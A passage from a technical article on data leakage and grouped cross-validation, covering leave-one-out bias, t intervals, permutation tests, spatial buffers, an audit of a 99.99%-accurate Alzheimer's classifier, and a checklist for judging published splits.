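George Austin, Itsik Pe'er and Tal Korem measured the effect on ordinary models in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. On random data, where AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and nearest-neighbour models averaged 0.48. The logistic regression datasets had at least 250 rows, so the problem is not limited to tiny samples. It is worst for strongly regularised models, whose predictions stay close to the average training label. Tuning by leave-one-out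 can therefore favour too little regularisation.

One solution is to remove one more training example, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the held-out one. In the ten-patient example, every model then trains on four ill and four well patients, and the uninformative model scores 0.5. On 49 public datasets, each reduced to 50 rows, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four published medical analyses, the gains were only 0.005 to 0.021. The method can also remove whole units, but it then equalises the classes exactly only if the units have the same number of rows.

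R-squared has a similar problem. Suppose each of *G* units has one numeric label and the model predicts the mean of the training units. Leaving a unit out shifts that mean away from it, which makes every error *G*/(*G* − 1) times the unit's distance from the overall mean. If the analyst compares these errors with those from always predicting the overall mean,

R-squared = 1 − [*G*/(*G* − 1)]².

R² is −0.56 with five units, −0.23 with ten and −0.11 with twenty, although the model is no worse than a constant guess. Comparing the model with each fold's training mean gives the correct value of 0.

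### Intervals and p-values

A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. That multiplier is appropriate only when the standard error is well estimated, which isn't possible with a handful of units. A t-distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are units corrects for this.

| Units | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 12.71 | 4.30 | 3.18 | 2.78 | 2.26 | 2.09 |

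Suppose a model's accuracy on five held-out patients is 62%, 71%, 75%, 80% and 92%. The mean is 76% and the standard error is 5.0 points. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean, runs from 66% to 86%. The 95% t interval runs from 62% to 90%. With five independent, normally distributed scores, the usual interval would contain the true mean only 88% of the time.

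Even the t interval is approximate. The five models share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent, and accuracies near 100% are not normally distributed. In simulations comparing two models, Bowyer and colleagues found that t intervals contained the true difference more often than the usual intervals did, but with very few questions the t intervals could be more than 100 percentage points wide. Listing the five accuracies is at least as informative as the interval. The unit bootstrap does not help, because with five units its spread is about 11% too small even before allowing for the t interval's larger multiplier.

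A permutation test does not rely on the normal distribution. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels among units, reruns the whole grouped cross-validation each time, and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as good as the real one. If each unit has a single label, all its rows must receive the same new label. Leave-one-out bias does not invalidate this test, because the bias affects the shuffled scores in the same way.

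With three ill and three well patients, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. One of them is the real assignment, so the permutation p-value can't be below 1/20, or 0.05, even for a perfect model. For many learners the limit is 0.10, because swapping "ill" and "well" for every patient produces the same AUROC. With four patients in each group, there are 70 assignments, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.014, or 0.029 for learners unaffected by the swap. No two-class dataset with six or fewer units can give a permutation p-value below 0.05.

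A permutation test has fewer possible label assignments when the groups are unequal. If one patient in ten is ill, there are ten assignments and the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. If two are ill, there are 45 and the smallest is 0.022. Shuffling labels across individual rows would allow far more assignments and much smaller p-values, but it would treat a patient's scans as if they came from different people.

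### One unit: blocks and buffers

With a single mesh or satellite image, there is no second unit to hold out. The analyst can still divide it into contiguous blocks, train the model on some of them and test it on others. Rows on either side of a boundary are still neighbours, so the analyst has to leave an unused buffer between the training and test blocks.

The width of the buffer depends on how far the features reach. Suppose a model classifies each pixel from a square patch that extends *r* pixels in every direction. If a test pixel is more than *r* pixels from every training pixel, its patch contains no training pixels. But the patches of training and test pixels can still overlap in the gap between them. To prevent any overlap, the distance must be at least

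*d* = 2*r* + 1.

With *r* = 2, a pixel in column 0 uses columns −2 to 2, and one in column 4 uses columns 2 to 6, so they share column 2. A pixel in column 5 shares no columns with the one in column 0. The features in the Mercedes-Benz study reached four rings of neighbours, so training and test elements on a single mesh would need to be at least nine steps apart to avoid overlap.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to Salinas, an image of farmland with 54,129 labelled pixels. Researchers have often split it by pixel and reported accuracies above 99%. In a random split that used about 8% of the labelled pixels for training, 48% of the test pixels were directly next to a training pixel.

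The researchers then made contiguous blocks with a narrow buffer. The smallest distance between training and test pixels was only 2, too little for models that use patches. They therefore also dropped any pixel whose 5 × 5 patch included the buffer or another part of the split. This kept 94% of the test pixels but only 68% of the training pixels.

The average F1 of ten models across 16 types of land cover was 0.944 with random pixels and 0.779 with blocks. The ranking also changed, with one model falling from third to eighth. When the random split had as few training pixels as the block split, the average was 0.926, so the smaller training set explains only 0.018 of the 0.165 drop. Some of the remaining drop probably comes from harder test pixels. The excluded pixels were easier than average, and putting them back raised the scores of the five models that use single pixels by 0.003 to 0.091.

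Wide patches can make such a test impossible. One large pretrained model needed patches extending 16 pixels in each direction, but no training block could hold a patch extending more than 12. Testing that model would require a different split or a larger image.

A buffer based on the features does not guarantee that the labels are independent, because a field of one crop may extend well beyond the buffer. If the model will be used to label the rest of the same field, nearby training pixels are legitimate. But if it will map a distant part of the image, the buffer should also cover the distance over which labels resemble each other.

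Blocks from one image cannot show how the model will do on another image, however they are arranged. In the blood-pressure model, an analyst with eight training readings from one patient would measure an error of 1.125 on that patient's other readings, but the expected error on a different patient is 3.125. The difference comes from variation between patients, which cannot be estimated from one patient. Error bars calculated from blocks likewise leave out variation between images. Faghih and colleagues describe the size of their drop as specific to Salinas.

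### Advice by number of units

The table applies to models that will be used on new units. The boundaries between its rows are rules of thumb, and the number of units in the rarest class matters as much as the total.

| Units | How to split | What to report | What the data cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocks, with a buffer based on the reach of the features | The score for other parts of the same unit, with the buffer width | Any estimate for a new unit |
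| 2–4 | Leave one unit out, with all settings fixed in advance | Each unit's score, without an average as the headline | A useful interval or a significant permutation test |
| 5–9 | Leave one unit out, or one pair for AUROC, with settings fixed in advance | Each unit's score, the mean and a t interval | A choice between models with similar scores. With five or six units, a p-value below 0.05 |
| 10–19 | Leave one unit out, or one pair for AUROC. Tune only a few settings, using grouped inner folds | The same, plus a permutation test by unit if each unit has one label | A precise score, or reliable results for a class found in only two or three units |
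| 20–50 | Five or ten grouped folds, repeated with new partitions, or leave one unit out. Nest the folds if tuning | The mean over units and the pooled score, with intervals based on units | Small differences between models, unless they are consistent across units |

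## Checking whether a published split can be trusted

Someone reviewing a paper or buying a model usually gets a score and a few sentences on how the developers tested it. Careful reading can reveal reasons to doubt the score, but confirming it requires the data, the code or at least a list of which units were in which fold.

### What to look for in a paper

The number of units is the first thing to check. A test set of 3,000 images could come from just ten patients, only two of them healthy. The paper should give the number of units per class in both the training and test data.

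A paper should also identify the group key, for example by stating that "all scans of a patient were in the same fold". "Five-fold cross-validation" and "stratified five-fold cross-validation" don't identify it. If the key isn't given, the row counts sometimes offer a clue. When units differ a lot in size, whole units rarely add up to exactly 20% of the rows, so a test set of exactly that size suggests a split by row. This check doesn't work if every unit has the same number of rows.

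The order of the steps matters too. "We selected the 50 features most associated with the diagnosis and then ran ten-fold cross-validation" describes a leak, no matter how the folds were made. If the researchers augmented their images, the paper should state that they split the data first or kept all versions of an image together. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) recommends checking for leakage at the level of the patient, visit, image, segment, site and time, since a split that is clean at one level can still leak at another.

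A missing answer is not evidence of a leak. In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025), Young, Gates and colleagues sorted 44 studies by risk of leakage. The 27 that confirmed a split by person had a mean accuracy of 78.5%. The six with clear or probable leakage, or several other serious flaws, averaged 97.1%, and the 11 with unclear descriptions averaged 91.3%. One would expect a figure in between if some of the unclear studies leaked and others didn't, although the studies also differed in data and task. Until the authors answer, it is safest to assume that an unexplained score applies only to units the model has already seen.

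*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a Princeton University web page by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes four papers on predicting civil war whose main findings failed because of leakage errors that weren't visible in the text. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" with specific arguments that no leakage occurred, but a reader can verify the answers only by rerunning the analysis.

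### An audit of a 99.99% accurate classifier

In *Analysis of Features of Alzheimer's Disease*, Odusami, Maskeliūnas and colleagues (2021) trained an image-recognition network called ResNet-18 on slices of functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain over time. The network learned to distinguish pairs of groups drawn from healthy people, people with Alzheimer's, and people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), some of them classed as early or late. Accuracy reached 99.99% for early MCI against Alzheimer's. They report a split of 17 people for training and eight for validation, so the study appears to meet the most important requirement, which is to keep all of a person's slices on one side of the split.

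Other details in the paper are inconsistent. It gives the number of people as 413 in one place and 138 in another. One MCI group has only 13 members, too few to split into 17 and eight. The validation set has 27,310 images in the results and 30,095 in the conclusion.

A reader can also find an arithmetic problem without any data. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of negative rows that the model labels correctly. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so it must lie between them. For distinguishing people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, the paper reports an accuracy of 80.80%, a sensitivity of 91.83% and a specificity of 83.87%, which can't all describe the same predictions.

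Odusami and colleagues report scores on the same validation data they used to decide when to stop training, and they describe no separate test set. Accuracy was also lowest for separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, which is normally the easiest of these tasks. This is reason enough to ask for the code, though it doesn't show that the researchers split by slice.

In *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* (2022), Nicholas, To and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description because they couldn't get the code. They took 25 people per group from ADNI-3, a later phase of the project that had supplied the original scans, and drew 700 slices from each person. They first trained on 17 people per group and tested on the other eight. Then they split the slices without regard to which person they came from, training on 70% and testing on the remaining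 30%.

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Replication, by person | Replication, by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early MCI or Alzheimer's | 99.99 | 45.24 | 79.55 |
| Late MCI or Alzheimer's | 99.95 | 44.12 | 84.58 |
| MCI or early MCI | 99.95 | 46.22 | 89.86 |
| Early or late MCI | 99.76 | 53.08 | 83.90 |
| Healthy or early MCI | 98.74 | 40.04 | 86.90 |
| Healthy or late MCI | 92.23 | 56.97 | 84.12 |
| Healthy or Alzheimer's | 80.80 | 48.53 | 73.18 |
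| Median | 99.76 | 46.22 | 84.12 |

When the data were split by person, the network did no better than guessing. Each comparison had only 16 test people, so the standard error could be as large as 12.5 percentage points, and the network may be modestly better than guessing. But a method that is right more than 99% of the time on new people would hardly ever score 45% on 16 of them.

In six of the seven by-person comparisons, the reported accuracy is higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity. With equal numbers of test slices in each group, accuracy should be the average of the two. For early against late MCI, the reported accuracy is 53.08%, but the sensitivity and specificity are 23.96% and 42.78%, which average about 33%. All seven by-slice results pass this check. The exact by-person figures are therefore doubtful, though the network failed on new people whether we use the reported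 accuracy or the average.

Splitting by slice brought the replication's scores much closer to the original ones because the network could recognise people from their other slices, as it did in the MRI experiment with random diagnoses. This shows that a split by slice can produce high scores, but not that Odusami and colleagues used one. Their paper describes a split by person, and even the replication's by-slice scores fall 8 to 20 points short of theirs. Choosing settings on the validation data, a reporting error or some difference between the groups' scans might also have raised the original scores. Nicholas and colleagues wrote that they could not identify the cause.

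In *Reply to Nicholas et al* (2022), Odusami and colleagues objected that ADNI-3 used different scanning protocols. They pointed to a change in resolution, but that change was for diffusion MRI, a different kind of scan. They also ran their own model on ADNI-3. Its accuracy was 70.62% for early against late MCI and 77.30% for healthy people against early MCI, 29 and 21 points below their original results. They wrote that they had tried both ways of splitting, but they published only one figure per comparison and didn't say which split produced it. Both figures lie between the replication's by-person and by-slice results, so they don't settle the question. A list of the people and scans in each part of the original split would be much stronger evidence.

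### Checking the split itself

If the data is available, the quickest check is to look for group keys that appear in both the training and test data of the same fold. Any overlap means the split divided a unit. A developer who can't share patient records can usually still share a table of scrambled identifiers and fold numbers.

Finding no overlap is reassuring only if the grouping key identifies each unit correctly. A patient with two hospital numbers can be on both sides of the split without triggering the check. Keys can also merge different people. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* used a dataset of 70 people whose long ID numbers lost precision when exported to a text file, leaving only 39 distinct values. Such merging doesn't cause leakage, because it keeps more rows together, but it makes the folds coarser and any count of units wrong. The number of distinct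 keys should therefore match the number of units reported in the paper.

A search for near-copies can find shared units that the grouping key misses, such as a scan saved under two names or a patient who took part in two studies. The analyst finds the most similar training row for each test row, then inspects the closest pairs. For text, the analyst can measure similarity by the overlap in five-word runs, as Kocur did.

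The result of a duplicate search depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Korkmaz searched 2,015 ovarian tumour samples from 14 studies for pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 in gene activity. Even with whole studies held out, 21,435 pairs crossed the split. Korkmaz suggests that they are repeat measurements or samples from patients who appear in more than one study. But each sample appears in about 21 of these pairs on average, so many are probably similar tumours from different patients. Measuring the similarity between rows from units known to be different would give a better threshold. The search can also miss rows from the same unit, because two scans of one patient taken years apart may not look like copies.

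### Checking whether the model can recognise units

Another check is to train a classifier to identify which unit each row came from. The analyst replaces the labels with the group key, splits each unit's rows between the training and test data, and compares the test accuracy with chance. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (2021) reports such a test on recordings of children's movements, in which the classifiers identified every child correctly.

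High accuracy at predicting the unit shows that the features would let a model identify units if a split divided them. It doesn't show that the published split divided them, and such features are harmless when the folds are properly grouped. Low accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, because a model can interpolate between neighbouring rows without identifying their unit.

The permutation test described earlier can check the whole procedure. The analyst shuffles the labels across patients, keeping one label per patient, and reruns the published code from the beginning with its original split. If the AUROCs from many repeats centre well above 0.5, the model is getting information about the test labels from somewhere other than the disease.

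Three mistakes can make this check misleading:

- Shuffling individual rows breaks the link between a patient and a label, so even a badly leaking split scores about 0.5. In Korkmaz's ovarian cancer data, four versions of an analysis, one of them with deliberately leaky features, all had shuffled scores centred near 0.5 and the same p-value of 0.002.
- Shuffling after computing the features hides any leak through a feature built from labels, because that feature still contains the old labels.
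- Shuffling the labels without retraining the model tests only whether its predictions are related to the real labels. In Korkmaz's simulations with a genuine signal and no leakage, that test was significant 84% of the time.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues designed this check for units with a single label, so it doesn't apply directly to mesh elements. The results of a pooled leave-one-out analysis can also centre below 0.5 for the reasons given earlier, which could hide a small leak.

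### Rerunning with grouped folds

The most direct check is to rerun the analysis with grouped folds and change nothing else. If anything else changes, its effect may be mistaken for the effect of the split.

Korkmaz's ovarian cancer analysis shows how large that error can be. It predicted three-year survival from the activity of 2,000 genes. The AUROC was 0.610 in a careful analysis that held out whole studies and 0.810 in a deliberately leaky one that used random folds. Korkmaz then changed one thing at a time.

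| Change | AUROC before | AUROC after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop preselecting 100 genes in each fold | 0.610 | 0.682 | 0.072 |
| Replace held-out studies with random folds | 0.682 | 0.717 | 0.035 |
| Add three leaky features | 0.717 | 0.810 | 0.093 |

The split accounts for only 0.035 of the 0.200 difference. The first change wasn't even a leak, since the model simply worked better when it could choose among all the genes. (The shares could differ if the changes came in another order.)

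A single grouped rerun can also mislead when the dataset has few units, because one unlucky split can produce a large gap. Repeating both versions with several different splits reduces that risk. A small gap may only mean that this model can't exploit the dependence.

### How common the problem is

The widest count, which covers every kind of leakage, comes from Kapoor and Narayanan. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), they found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Princeton University last updated their list in May 2024, when it included 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews and critiques. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that a total of about 650 is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields have found leakage in most of the papers sampled.

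Only part of that total concerns shared units. Eight of the 41 sources, accounting for 108 papers, list dependence between training and test data as the only error. Three others, accounting for 188 papers, list it alongside different errors. The rates vary widely, as one review found the problem in all 17 satellite-imaging papers it examined, and another found it in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers. These figures can't give a rate for science as a whole, because researchers tend to review fields where they already suspect trouble.

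Two reviews from 2026 found that studies often don't describe their split well enough for readers to judge it. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) examined 278 studies. About 31% of them cut scans into slices or patches. Few of those that then used image-recognition networks reported a split by person, though the review gives no exact count. Only about 4% of all the studies tested their model on an independent group of people.

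*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson's Disease Detection* (Gorce and Jacquier-Bret, 2026) reviewed 30 studies that used handwriting or drawings. Only four reported keeping each person's data on one side of the split, and the reviewers rated all 30 at high risk of bias. The combined sensitivity was about 94% and specificity about 92%. Combining studies makes the averages more precise but can't remove an error that many of the studies share. The other 26 studies may not all have leaked data between training and test sets, but their scores are weak evidence of performance on new patients.

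*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) is more encouraging. It rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage, and almost all of them described their splits explicitly. Practice may also be improving. Young and colleagues found that the share of Alzheimer's studies at high risk fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to 10% in 2022–2023, though the earlier period had only three studies. Older surveys, such as Saeb and colleagues', which found random folds in 45% of sensor studies, may therefore overstate the problem in current work.

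### What to do after finding a leak

The first step is to rerun the full analysis with the correct split, including feature selection and tuning. Replacing only the final score isn't enough, because the developers probably chose the model for its performance on familiar units, and that choice can change. For example, the civil war papers reported that complex models beat logistic regression, but the complex models were not substantively better after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. If the developers have already used the grouped test units to compare many versions, they need new units for the final score.

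The corrected report should give both scores so that readers can see how much of the original claim still holds. The grouped score should be the main result if the model is meant for new units. The developers should also explain what changed between the two runs and release the fold assignments. Young and colleagues found that code was available for only 22.7% of the Alzheimer's studies.

A correction has to reach the people who rely on the original number, through a journal notice for a paper or a message to existing customers for a product. Reviewers who pooled the old score in a meta-analysis also need to know. An outsider who suspects a leak should normally ask the authors for the split first, and can publish a comment if the answer doesn't resolve it. A leak isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Narayanan writes that his own applied work has had several such failures and that he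 expects more.

A buyer can avoid much of the dispute over a published split by testing the finished model on units collected after its training ended. If the model gives one diagnosis per patient and gets 80% of 50 new patients right, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. This estimate is too imprecise to separate two good models, but precise enough to refute a claimed accuracy of 99%.

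### Checklist

1. The developers state whether the rows, the units or the sites will be new when people use the model, and the split matches that use.
2. The paper gives the number of units in the training and test data, for each class.
3. The group key has a clear definition, and the number of distinct keys matches the number of units.
4. No key appears on both sides of any split, including the splits used for tuning and early stopping.
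5. Someone has searched for near-copies across the split and inspected the closest pairs.
6. Augmented versions of a row stay with the original, and oversampling uses only training units.
7. Scaling, feature selection and any feature built from labels use only the training units in each fold.
8. The developers chose the model, its settings and its threshold without using the test units.
9. The reported numbers are consistent with each other, and the error bars treat units as the independent observations.
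10. With labels shuffled by unit before any other step, the full procedure scores no better than guessing.
11. The fold assignments and out-of-fold predictions are available, preferably with the code.
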